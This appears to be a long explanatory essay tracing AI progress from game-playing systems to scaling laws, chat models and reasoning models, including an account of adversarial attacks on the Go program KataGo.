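Poker has exact rules and is fast to simulate, but players can't see each other's cards, so a good player has to be unpredictable as well as strong. Libratus, the Carnegie Mellon program, used counterfactual regret minimization rather than a neural network. In this method, a program plays against itself and keeps a "regret" for each action, a running total of how much better that action would have done than what the program did. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If raising has a regret of 3, calling 1 and folding −2, it raises 75% of the time, calls 25% of the time and never folds. Over many rounds, the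 average strategy in a two-player game approaches one that no opponent can exploit.

Libratus computed an outline strategy for a simplified version of poker in advance, then worked out more detailed strategies for the situations that came up during play. In January 2017 it beat four professionals over 120,000 hands. Pluribus extended the approach to six-player poker in 2019. Computing its outline strategy cost less than $150 at the cloud computing prices of the time.

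Leading general systems don't use this algorithm, but one lesson from the poker work lasted longer. Noam Brown, who built both programs with Tuomas Sandholm, found that letting a poker program search for about 20 seconds improved its play as much as making its precomputed strategy 100,000 times larger. Brown joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on o1, the company's first reasoning model.

### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

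Video games against human teams are messier than Go because players see only part of the map, act many times a second and may wait half an hour to learn whether an early decision was good. OpenAI Five handled this with an existing algorithm and a lot of compute, which is why Gwern counts it as evidence for scaling. After beating the world champions in April 2019, it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public, so the defeats Chollet cites were rare. OpenAI had already used the same algorithm and training code for its robot hand.

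DeepMind trained AlphaStar as it had first trained AlphaGo, by imitation and then reinforcement learning. AlphaStar learned from recordings of human StarCraft matches, and then many versions of it played in a league, where some were trained to find weaknesses in others. It beat each of two professionals 5–0, but a version that had to move its view around the map as people do lost a live exhibition game in January 2019. By October that year, an improved AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the official game server. The league has had little visible effect on general systems. Companies also build chat models by imitation and then reinforcement learning, but AlphaGo had already used that sequence, so the similarity isn't a reason to credit AlphaStar.

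### Uses outside games

DeepMind and Google carried these methods into other fields by restating a problem as a game. The table lists four of the best-known results.

| System | Published | What counts as a move | What counts as a good score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip layout | June 2021 | Placing one block of a chip | Short wires and little crowding | Layouts in under six hours, used in Google's own AI chips |
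| MuZero for video compression | February 2022 | Choosing how heavily to compress the next frame | Better picture quality than its own past attempts, within a size limit | About 4% less data for the same quality on YouTube videos |
| AlphaTensor | October 2022 | Adding one multiplication to a method for multiplying grids of numbers (matrices) | Fewer multiplications | 47 multiplications instead of 49 for 4×4 grids in arithmetic with only 0 and 1 |
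| AlphaDev | June 2023 | Adding one machine instruction to a program | A correct and fast program | Short lists sorted up to 70% faster, now in a standard C++ code library |

All four problems have the features that made games tractable. A computer can run the encoder, check the multiplication or time the sorting program, so no person has to judge the outcome. The method did spread beyond games, but only to problems of this kind, and each system still did a single job.

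The chip result is also disputed, and its method is based on OpenAI Five's algorithm rather than on AlphaGo. In 2023 a team at the University of California, San Diego, reported that older software often matched or beat Google's method. Google replied that the team had skipped a stage of training on earlier chips and used far less computation. AlphaTensor's lead was short because in 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses general language models to write and improve programs, found better methods for multiplying matrices of many sizes.

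### From game-playing to chat models

OpenAI Five's algorithm has had a wider influence than the system itself. It is called proximal policy optimization (PPO), and OpenAI published it in July 2017 after trying it on simulated robots and Atari games. Reinforcement learning can easily wreck a working system by changing it too much after one batch of experience, and PPO limits each change. For each action it maximizes the smaller of two numbers:

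r × A and clip(r) × A

A is how much better the action turned out than expected, r is how many times more likely the updated system is to choose it, and "clip" keeps r between 0.8 and 1.2. If A is 2 and the update would make the action 1.5 times as likely, r times A is 3, but clipped r times A is 2.4. PPO uses the smaller number, so raising the action's probability by more than 20% in one round has no added benefit.

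The method used to train language models to write helpful answers, a task with no score to maximize, also came out of work on games. In June 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. A second network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the agent's reward. The method worked on several Atari games, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. In 2019 OpenAI applied the method to GPT-2, using PPO to train the model. InstructGPT, in early 2022, used the same approach at a larger scale. Raters compared the model's answers, a reward network learned to predict their preferences, and PPO trained the language model to score well without drifting too far from its original behaviour. OpenAI used nearly the same procedure for ChatGPT.

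OpenAI Five didn't give rise to ChatGPT's training method. Both used an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), though the Dota project gave OpenAI evidence that PPO would keep working at a very large scale. PPO was helpful but not essential to chat models. Many developers have instead used direct preference optimization, a method published in 2023 that trains a language model on human comparisons without a reinforcement learning loop. The 2017 experiments were closer to a missed signal than the famous matches were, because they supplied a reward for tasks that had none and drew little public notice.

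### Did AlphaGo lead to reasoning models?

Hassabis's account of the years since the Seoul match implies that today's reasoning systems descend directly from AlphaGo, and there are good reasons to think so. A reasoning model tries a problem many times, gets a reward when a checkable answer is right, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked, much as AlphaGo learned from games it won. Both also improve when they spend more computation on each decision, which was the lesson Brown drew from poker. AlphaProof is the clearest example of a system descended directly from AlphaGo.

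Reasoning models differ greatly from AlphaGo, though. Most don't train against an opponent, and the published recipes don't use tree search. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it described the training in unusual detail. Its researchers had tried a tree search inspired by AlphaGo but abandoned it, because text offers far more possible continuations than a board game and they couldn't train a reliable value network. They succeeded with a simplified relative of PPO. They also started with a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text, which did not come from AlphaGo's line of work. OpenAI hasn't published the full method behind o1, so outsiders can't properly trace its origins.

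On the available evidence, AlphaGo showed that reinforcement learning and extra computation before each move could help a system surpass the human players it learned from. This encouraged people to try the same approach with language, though most of the components of those language systems came from other work. An observer in 2016 would have been right to raise their estimate of what reinforcement learning could do, but wrong to expect the next general system to develop from a Go program.

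### Beating superhuman programs

AlphaGo's successors are far stronger than any person in normal play, but they have weaknesses that a human beginner would not have. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It had no access to KataGo's parameters, but it could query KataGo's network for the move it would play in any position.

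Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, more than it needs to be superhuman. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. The attacker leads KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% until just before the capture.

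The attacker loses to amateurs, even though it beats a program that beats every professional. These results don't fit on the single scale of strength that Grace's calculation relied on. People can also learn the attack. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone.

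KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attack stopped working, but with further training the attacker won 47% of games against a defended version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

- Against KataGo's own defence, a new attacker won 56% of games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
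- They ran nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns learning to beat each other. A fresh attacker then won 81% of games against the final version at 512 positions per move, for less than 5% of its training computation.
- They replaced KataGo's type of network with a Transformer, in case the old design caused the blind spot, and ring attacks beat that too.

Wang and colleagues suspect that self-play itself leaves systems open to exploitation. A system that plays only copies of itself has little reason to learn about mistakes that those copies never exploit. DeepMind trained its StarCraft system in a league of players partly to address this problem. Wang and colleagues suggest that such populations might be harder to exploit, though training them would take more computation.

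AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016 by playing well, but observers who inferred a human-like grasp of Go from the score were wrong. A program could play at a very high average level without understanding rings of stones, a concept people pick up easily.

### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat the AI KataGo two games to one with a handicap. Shin placed two stones before KataGo's first move, and KataGo received only half a point of compensation for moving second instead of the usual 7.5 or so. The American Go teacher Nate Morse told Frank Lantz, who writes the blog Donkeyspace, that the handicap was worth about 18 points. *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, put Shin's chance of winning at the start of the deciding game at 99%.

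The time limits also favoured Shin. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, Shin had five hours for each game plus extra 30-second periods, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating during Shin's turns. Morse said the organizers had also turned down some of the features that make KataGo aggressive in handicap games.

Shin lost the first game after starting a fight in the centre. He then won by 4.5 points and by 11.5, mostly by avoiding complications and protecting his lead. In the second game he chose a long opening sequence that fills a corner, and played it correctly because he had memorized it while studying KataGo. He used ordinary play rather than the ring trick. The result was remarkable, since FineArt, another leading program, wins about 90% of casual games against professionals at the same handicap, according to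 Morse. But three handicap games can't show that people have caught up. Without a handicap, Lee and Ke won one of their eight games against AlphaGo. The sponsors plan to repeat the match every year against a stronger setup.

### General models that play games

DeepMind tried to turn game-playing skill into a general system with Gato in 2022. It trained one Transformer to imitate recordings from 604 tasks, and Gato reached at least half the expert score on about 450 of them. Gato could switch between tasks that would each have needed a separate network under AlphaZero's method. But it depended on specialist reinforcement learning agents for many of those recordings, and its clearest descendant, RoboCat, controlled robot arms.

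Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025, with software that supplied maps and other help. According to Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog on the future of AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps over several months, and another Anthropic model, Fable, finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours. The blog's author had predicted in January, with 80% confidence, that by the end of the year a model would play such a game as well as a typical ten-year-old, with no special training and only general-purpose software connecting it to the game. The author counted the prediction as met by August.

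OpenAI Five needed 45,000 years of practice to learn one game. Fable needed 50 hours, but it had already read a vast amount of text, which probably included guides to such a popular game. A harder prediction avoided that problem by using a newer game, *Slay the Spire 2*. It gave a 20% chance that a model would match a top player with 50 hours of practice. By August no model had done so. In one project, agents using software built for the game won 6 of 10 runs at the easiest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly harder one.

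The author also argues that Fable learned *FireRed* more efficiently than a child would. The comparison assumes that a child's brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and that a leading model uses about 4 × 10^11 for each token, or piece of a word. A model would then have to process 2,500 tokens a second to use as much computation as the child. The brain estimate is very rough, and the comparison leaves out the computation used to train the model before it saw the game. Even so, Pokémon is the case in which one system could play a long game in addition to the many unrelated tasks it already did, which none of the celebrated champions could do.

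## Image recognition and large language models

Game research contributed little to the models that finished Pokémon alongside their other work. They came from a series of results, beginning with a contest for labelling photographs, in which researchers gave a general method far more data and compute.

### AlexNet

In 2007 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began building ImageNet, which grew to 14 million photographs in nearly 22,000 categories. Most researchers then worked with small datasets and doubted that existing algorithms could make use of so many pictures. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a mentor told Li that she had taken the idea "way too far". When she presented ImageNet in 2009, the conference gave it a poster instead of a talk. Li then started an annual contest using 1.4 million of the images, and its first two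 years seemed to confirm the doubts. The 2010 winner was only slightly better than existing methods, and the 2011 winner barely improved on it.

Neural networks had a poor reputation too. In the 1990s banks used Yann LeCun's networks to read cheques, but the networks did badly on larger and more complex images, and many researchers moved on. AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered in the 2012 contest, was close to LeCun's old design but had 60 million parameters, compared with 60,000 in LeCun's 1998 network. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, about ten percentage points below the previous winner's. It also used some newer training techniques, so scale may not explain all of the improvement, but size was by far the biggest change. AlexNet ran on two graphics cards made for video games.

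Within about two years, other areas had taken up deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. Google bought the three researchers' newly formed company within months, for $44 million. In late 2013 a group at Berkeley adapted a network trained on ImageNet to find objects in cluttered scenes, and raised the best score on a standard test by more than 30%. DeepMind's Atari-playing system appeared a month later, and Google researchers applied deep networks to translation in 2014. Hinton's group had trained a speech recognition network on graphics cards in 2009, so AlexNet sped up a change that was already under way.

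Image recognition kept improving quickly after AlexNet's 2012 result. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) found that image classifiers took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person, which they did with AlexNet, and only three more to pass a trained one. The trained human level comes from one annotator, who made errors on 5.1% of 1,500 images, so the date of passing it is approximate. The method also spread to other fields that had enough data. AlexNet could only sort pictures into 1,000 categories, so general capability took much longer to follow, with GPT-3 coming eight years later. An observer in 2012 would have been right to expect fast progress wherever researchers had large labelled datasets, but AlexNet gave little reason to expect one network that could do many jobs.

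### BERT and GPT-2

Labeling ImageNet's 14 million images was expensive because Li's team hired online workers and had three people check each one. Text doesn't need human labels, because a developer can hide a word, train a network to guess it and check the guess against the original.

Google's BERT learned in this way from 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) hid 15% of the tokens in each passage and trained a Transformer to fill them in from the words on both sides. They then fine-tuned the network for each task by adding one output layer and adjusting all the parameters using labelled examples. Each fine-tuning run took at most an hour on one Google AI chip. BERT set records on 11 language tests. It scored 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, compared with 72.8 for OpenAI's first GPT model.

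BERT was still a general method rather than a general system, because each task had its own fine-tuned copy. Devlin and colleagues argued that reading only from left to right seriously handicapped OpenAI's GPT, since it could use only the words before the one it was predicting. In support, a version of BERT the same size as GPT averaged 79.6 on the GLUE tasks, compared with GPT's 75.1. Later events partly overturned their argument, because a left-to-right model can write, which lets it attempt almost any language task without a new output layer. Leading chat models kept BERT's approach of training on raw text first and adapting the model afterwards, but dropped the fill-in-the-blank training. BERT therefore correctly signalled the value of raw text but was misleading about design. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) credits BERT's success with starting a "gold rush" towards larger language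 models.

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word, in February 2019. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training raises the probability of the token that did. To write, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages and gave it 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT had. Web pages include questions with answers and articles with summaries, and Gwern's argument for scaling relies on this kind of variety.

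OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) claimed that GPT-2 wrote "coherent paragraphs of text" and could do rudimentary translation, summarization and question answering without training on those tasks. It called the scores "far from state-of-the-art" and predicted that they would rise with more compute and data. It also listed failures, such as stories in which fires burned under water, and estimated that about half the samples on familiar topics were reasonable. OpenAI initially withheld the full model because it feared misuse, which drew much of the press attention.

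Gary Marcus replied in January 2020 with *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient. He praised the model's fluency, then gave it descriptions of simple situations to complete. When a prompt put two trophies on a table and added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. For four plates with one cookie each, it gave 24 cookies. It scored about 20.6% on a small benchmark he had made. Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, had told *The New Yorker* that predicting the next word perfectly would amount to understanding. Marcus answered that people understand sentences they didn't predict, and that prediction is only one component of understanding. He concluded that it was "time to consider investing in different approaches".

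OpenAI expected the same method to improve with scale, while Marcus expected the faults he had found to persist unless the approach changed. Both forecasts could be checked against the next model.

### The scaling laws

In the same month as Marcus's essay, OpenAI researchers published a way to make the first forecast quantitative. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many Transformers of different sizes, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and measured each one's loss. Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.3.

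With plenty of data and long enough training, the loss followed a power law:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 ÷ N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, whatever the model's initial size. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for a model the size of GPT-2, equivalent to a probability of 10% for each correct token, and 1.60, or 20%, for one with 175 billion parameters. These figures are idealized, since real models rarely train for as long as the formula assumes. A similar law held for compute, with an exponent of 0.050, so ten times the compute, used efficiently, cut the loss by about 11%. The shape of the network, such as whether it was deep or wide, made little difference.

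Researchers had plotted scaling curves like these before. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) traces them back to 1993 and cites a broader study from 2017. The curves do not follow from any proof. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a scaling law a "local empirical model" whose slope can differ between experiments.

Kaplan and colleagues expected larger models to keep improving, but they didn't know whether a lower loss would make a model better at useful tasks. They also knew that the loss curve had to flatten eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and estimated that their scaling laws would break down at or before 10^12 parameters, give or take a factor of ten.

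### GPT-3

Four months later, GPT-3 tested both the power-law trend and the doubt about whether it would carry over to useful tasks. For *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They extended the trend to about a hundred times more compute and saw "only a slight (if any) departure from the power-law".

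Brown and colleagues then tested whether the models could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, the text a user gives the model. Suppose a prompt lists three English words, each followed by its French translation, and ends with a fourth English word. The most likely next word is the French for that fourth word, so a model that predicts text well will translate it. This doesn't change the model's parameters. Fine-tuning, which does change them, would take thousands of examples for the same task. The researchers usually gave between 10 and 100 examples, and larger models gained more from them than smaller ones did.

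GPT-3 answered 71.2% of the questions on one trivia test from memory, while a specialized system that could search 21 million documents answered 68.0%. But GPT-3 did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implies another, and it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for test questions and found many, but removing the affected questions changed most scores very little.

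Success after a few examples is close to what Chollet had asked for. But Brown and colleagues couldn't tell how much of GPT-3's success came from learning new tasks and how much came from recognizing tasks in its training data. GPT-3 must have learned translation during training, but they thought unscrambling words and using made-up words were more likely to be new to it.

Results on the LAMBADA benchmark show how hard it was to tell whether progress was slowing. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when doing so requires following the whole passage. Doubling the size of the best model, from 8 billion to 17 billion parameters, had recently added only 1.5 points. *Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) argued that models trained only on text would miss what people learn from seeing, acting and talking with others. An early version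 said that adding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". GPT-3, ten times larger than the previous best model, then scored 76.2%, a gain of 8 points, or about 2.4 per doubling. The later version of the paper accepted that scaling would bring more gains but said "the slope of the increase is quickly decreasing". These figures don't support that claim, though they compare models from different developers.

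Part of the shortfall came from the test itself. Nothing in the passage shows that the answer has to end the sentence, so a model given only the passage assigns some probability to words that would continue the sentence. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 86.4%.

Marcus and Davis (2020) wrote in *GPT-3, Bloviator* that hundreds of media outlets had covered GPT-3, but they doubted that it was an important step towards general AI. They gave examples of its failures, including a story that GPT-3 continued by having someone die after drinking cranberry juice mixed with grape juice. Two years later, the blogger Scott Alexander ran Marcus's old prompts through OpenAI's newest version of GPT-3. He reports in *My Bet*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that it got between five and seven right out of nine that GPT-2 had failed, and scored 4.5 out of 6 on those that the original GPT-3 had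 failed.

Alexander took this as evidence that larger models fix such errors, but OpenAI had changed the training as well as the size, so the test can't show which change fixed them. In a reply quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away, a position that is hard to test. His advice to invest elsewhere was easier to check and turned out badly, since the method he criticized went on to produce ChatGPT. His complaint that fluent models often state false things has stayed accurate for much longer.

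GPT-3 did well on all three scoring questions. Other laboratories reproduced the results with their own models, the method spread across the industry, and GPT-3 itself already had some general capability. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that several participants at a late 2020 workshop expected the trends to continue far beyond GPT-3's size.

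### Correcting the curve

Kaplan and colleagues had also wrongly advised developers to use most of any increase in compute for a bigger model. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much training text. Many laboratories followed this advice and trained ever larger models on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind to check this. In one of their three methods they fixed the compute, varied the model size, and looked for the size with the lowest loss. In another they fitted the losses to the formula

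L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

where D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. The next term is the penalty for a small model, and the last is the penalty for too little text. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so on a fixed budget a developer can shrink one penalty only by increasing the other. All three methods gave nearly the same answer, which was that model size and text should grow at the same rate. Ten times the compute should buy a model about 3.2 times larger, trained on about 3.2 times more text.

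The earlier study went wrong mainly in how it measured short training runs. Developers make smaller adjustments to a model as training proceeds, and the model does best if this reduction finishes just as the text runs out. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same long schedule and used the loss partway through as the result for a shorter run. This made training on less text look worse than it was and skewed their estimate of how quickly the amount of text should grow with model size. Most of their models were also very small.

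Hoffmann and colleagues then trained a model called Chinchilla, with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

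Chinchilla beat the other three on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. It was also cheaper to run because it was smaller.

Developers now often train models on far more than Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, and that some developers "overtrain" small models because these cost less to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

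The correction did not change the basic trend. It meant that developers could reach a lower loss with the same compute, so a forecaster who had relied on the 2020 curve would have been slightly too pessimistic. The estimated breakdown near 10^12 parameters depended on the faulty advice, under which developers would add text so slowly that large models would run short of it.

### Why a little-noticed curve was a good guide

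"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) received far less press coverage than GPT-2 or GPT-3, but it was a better guide to progress in the following years than most game victories. Its scaling curve was based on many training runs, including those of poor models, whereas a publicized win is a single result that a laboratory chose to announce after it succeeded. The curve also predicted the loss of a model that nobody had yet trained, so GPT-3 could have contradicted it within months.

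GPT-4 was a harder test of the curve in 2023. OpenAI accurately forecast its final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Before training finished, the company also registered an accurate prediction of how many problems GPT-4 would solve in a small set of programming tasks.

A smooth curve alone would not have been enough to predict broader progress. Error rates on ImageNet fell for years after 2012, and Go programs had improved steadily before AlphaGo, but neither trend was much help in predicting progress in other fields. The loss on text mattered because GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed that lowering it also improved translation, arithmetic and question answering. In January 2020 this link was still mostly a guess, so a careful observer needed the curve to estimate how fast the loss would fall and the announced models to see why that mattered.

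The curve also helped to cause the progress it predicted, because laboratories spent large sums on bigger models in the expectation of a return.

### Gato

In May 2022 DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* announced Gato, a network that could "play Atari, caption images, chat, stack blocks with a real robot arm" with one set of weights. It looked like the general system that game research had failed to produce. DeepMind turned words, images, button presses and joint movements into a single stream of tokens and trained a Transformer to predict the next token, as OpenAI had done with text. A short recording at the start of the stream showed Gato which task to do.

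Gato's results were modest but fairly solid. Beyond its scores across the 604 tasks, it matched or beat the average human on 23 of 51 Atari games and stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes in about half its attempts, compared with 49% for a specialized system, according to *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks*. Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, drew a much larger conclusion, writing "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over", The Decoder reported. Marcus replied that if his children made errors like Gato's, he would take them to a neurologist. He accepted scaling as one approach among several but objected to treating it as the only one, The Next Web reported.

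Gato had 1.2 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3, partly because it had to run quickly enough to control a robot. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) called Gato the first big attempt at a unified model for agents with bodies. In theory, learning many tasks together should make each one easier, but the paper noted that Gato did not yet fully benefit from sharing one network across tasks.

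General capability advanced quickly after Gato, with ChatGPT released six months later. That progress came from language models, to which Gato contributed little. De Freitas was right about scale, but Gato, which he used as evidence, was a poor guide to which model would benefit from it.

Robotics researchers have since returned to Gato's aim, but they now build on models already trained on text and images, because training a control system from scratch takes a lot of compute, as *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) explains. In 2023, Google DeepMind made RT-2 by training a model of this kind to output robot movements as tokens, and its Gemini Robotics models of 2025 are built on Gemini. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) adapted one model to robot control, games and computer interfaces. On a test of picking up objects in unfamiliar rooms, the adapted model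 succeeded 83% of the time and beat a specialist system that had access to the simulator's exact state. *OmniActor* (2025) lists several other agents that work both on screens and in physical settings.

These systems share Gato's idea that one network can treat actions and words as the same kind of token, though not all robot models of this period produce actions that way. They don't use Gato itself, and they get most of their general knowledge from language models. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) still describes one agent that works across environments and tasks as an objective, and proposes training agents to predict the consequences of their actions. Gato was an early example of a useful design, but the trained system itself led to little later work.

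### ChatGPT and GPT-4

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, changed public opinion more than any other result here, but its main novelty was that the public could use it. The underlying model had finished training early that year, and OpenAI's paying customers already had InstructGPT, which was trained on human preferences in nearly the same way. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so the important gain in usefulness came at the start of 2022 and drew far less attention.

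ChatGPT made InstructGPT's improvement available on a free web page where users could ask follow-up questions. Developers had to join a waiting list to use GPT-3 until November 2021. A year after ChatGPT's release, it had 100 million weekly users. For people who had followed InstructGPT, the release was weak evidence about capability but strong evidence about demand. For everyone else, it was a late but correct signal about capability, and ChatGPT's method became standard for chat models.

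GPT-4, released in March 2023, was a clear advance over GPT-3.5, the family of models behind ChatGPT. It scored 86.4% on MMLU, compared with 70.1% for GPT-3.5, and could accept images as well as text. OpenAI's most quoted claim was that GPT-4 scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, later estimated that it was around the 62nd percentile among first-time takers and around the 42nd on the essays. He attributed the difference to OpenAI's comparison group, which included many people who had failed before. The improvement over GPT-3.5 was large on any of these measures.

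OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or training compute, so outsiders could no longer use official figures to extend the scaling curve.

### Did pretraining stall?

In November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that year, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. A month later he told a conference that "pre-training as we know it will end", because there is only one internet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disagreed, writing on social media that "there is no wall". Around the same time, Understanding AI reported at least a chance that scaling laws would "run out of steam in the next few years".

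The main reason for doubt was the limited supply of text. Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that bigger models need proportionally more text, and *Experience Scaling* (2025) argues that the leading models have used up most of what is publicly accessible, faster than people write more. The scaling laws also predict part of the disappointment. Each cut of about 11% in the loss takes ten times as much compute as the last, so models could improve exactly as the laws predict and developers could still find the returns poor for the money.

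OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It scored 36.7% on a competition mathematics test, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, an earlier model without reasoning training, so more pretraining still helped. But o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 87.3% at a far lower price. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API that July.

The reports were therefore right that a larger pretraining run was no longer the cheapest way to improve a model. Reading them as a forecast of slower progress in AI was a mistake, because reasoning models raised performance quickly in 2025. Pretraining also kept improving. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, credited much of the gain to better pretraining and said there were no walls in sight. Google has an interest in making that claim, and it didn't publish the loss curves that would let others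 check it.

In OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues wrote that scaling pure prediction was "likely to hit limits", and suggested learning goals from people, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and adding images. Developers later did all three. The paper's discussion of limitations was a better forecast of the next five years than most of the headlines about GPT-3.

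## Mathematics results

Language models made some of their most visible gains from reinforcement learning in mathematics. Mathematics also allows a stricter check on announcements than most subjects, because contamination can inflate a benchmark score but a model can't have been trained on the proof of a theorem that no one has proved. The announced results start with school competition problems in 2022, and by November 2026 AI had helped solve the most famous open problem in mathematics.

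| Date | System | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Minerva (Google) | MATH | 50.3%; best earlier result 6.9% |
| January 2024 | AlphaGeometry (Google DeepMind) | 30 past olympiad geometry problems | 25 solved; best earlier result 10 |
| July 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 2024 olympiad | 28 of 42 points, silver standard |
| September 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | AIME 2024 | 74% |
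| December 2024 | o3 (OpenAI) | AIME 2024 | 96.7% |
| January 2025 | R1 (DeepSeek) | AIME 2024 | 79.8% |
| July 2025 | General language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 2025 olympiad | 35 of 42 points each, gold standard |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 98% |

MATH is a set of problems from American school competitions. AIME is an exam for strong American students, with 15 questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad write proofs for six problems. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of original, unpublished problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part.

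### Minerva and AlphaGeometry

Google made Minerva by training its language model PaLM further on scientific papers and web pages that contained mathematics. PaLM alone solved 8.8% of the MATH problems. Minerva solved 33.6% with one attempt per problem, and 50.3% when Google sampled many solutions to each and took the most common answer. It also correctly answered nearly a third of a set of undergraduate questions in physics, chemistry, biology and economics. Minerva used no reinforcement learning, so the gain came from better training text and more computation when answering.

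AlphaGeometry was narrower and could solve only geometry problems. Its language model, trained on 100 million computer-generated examples, suggested extra points and lines to draw, and a conventional program worked out what followed from them. On a set of 30 olympiad geometry problems, it nearly matched the average gold medallist, who would have solved about 26.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

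The recipe that DeepSeek published for R1, leaving out a small reward for correct formatting, runs as follows.

1. The developer starts with a language model that has finished pretraining.
2. The model writes 16 attempts at a problem with a known answer, each with as much working as it likes.
3. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. For programming problems, it runs the code against tests.
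4. Each attempt gets a score A, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so a right attempt gets +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58.
5. Training makes the attempts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely, with the same limit on each change that PPO uses.

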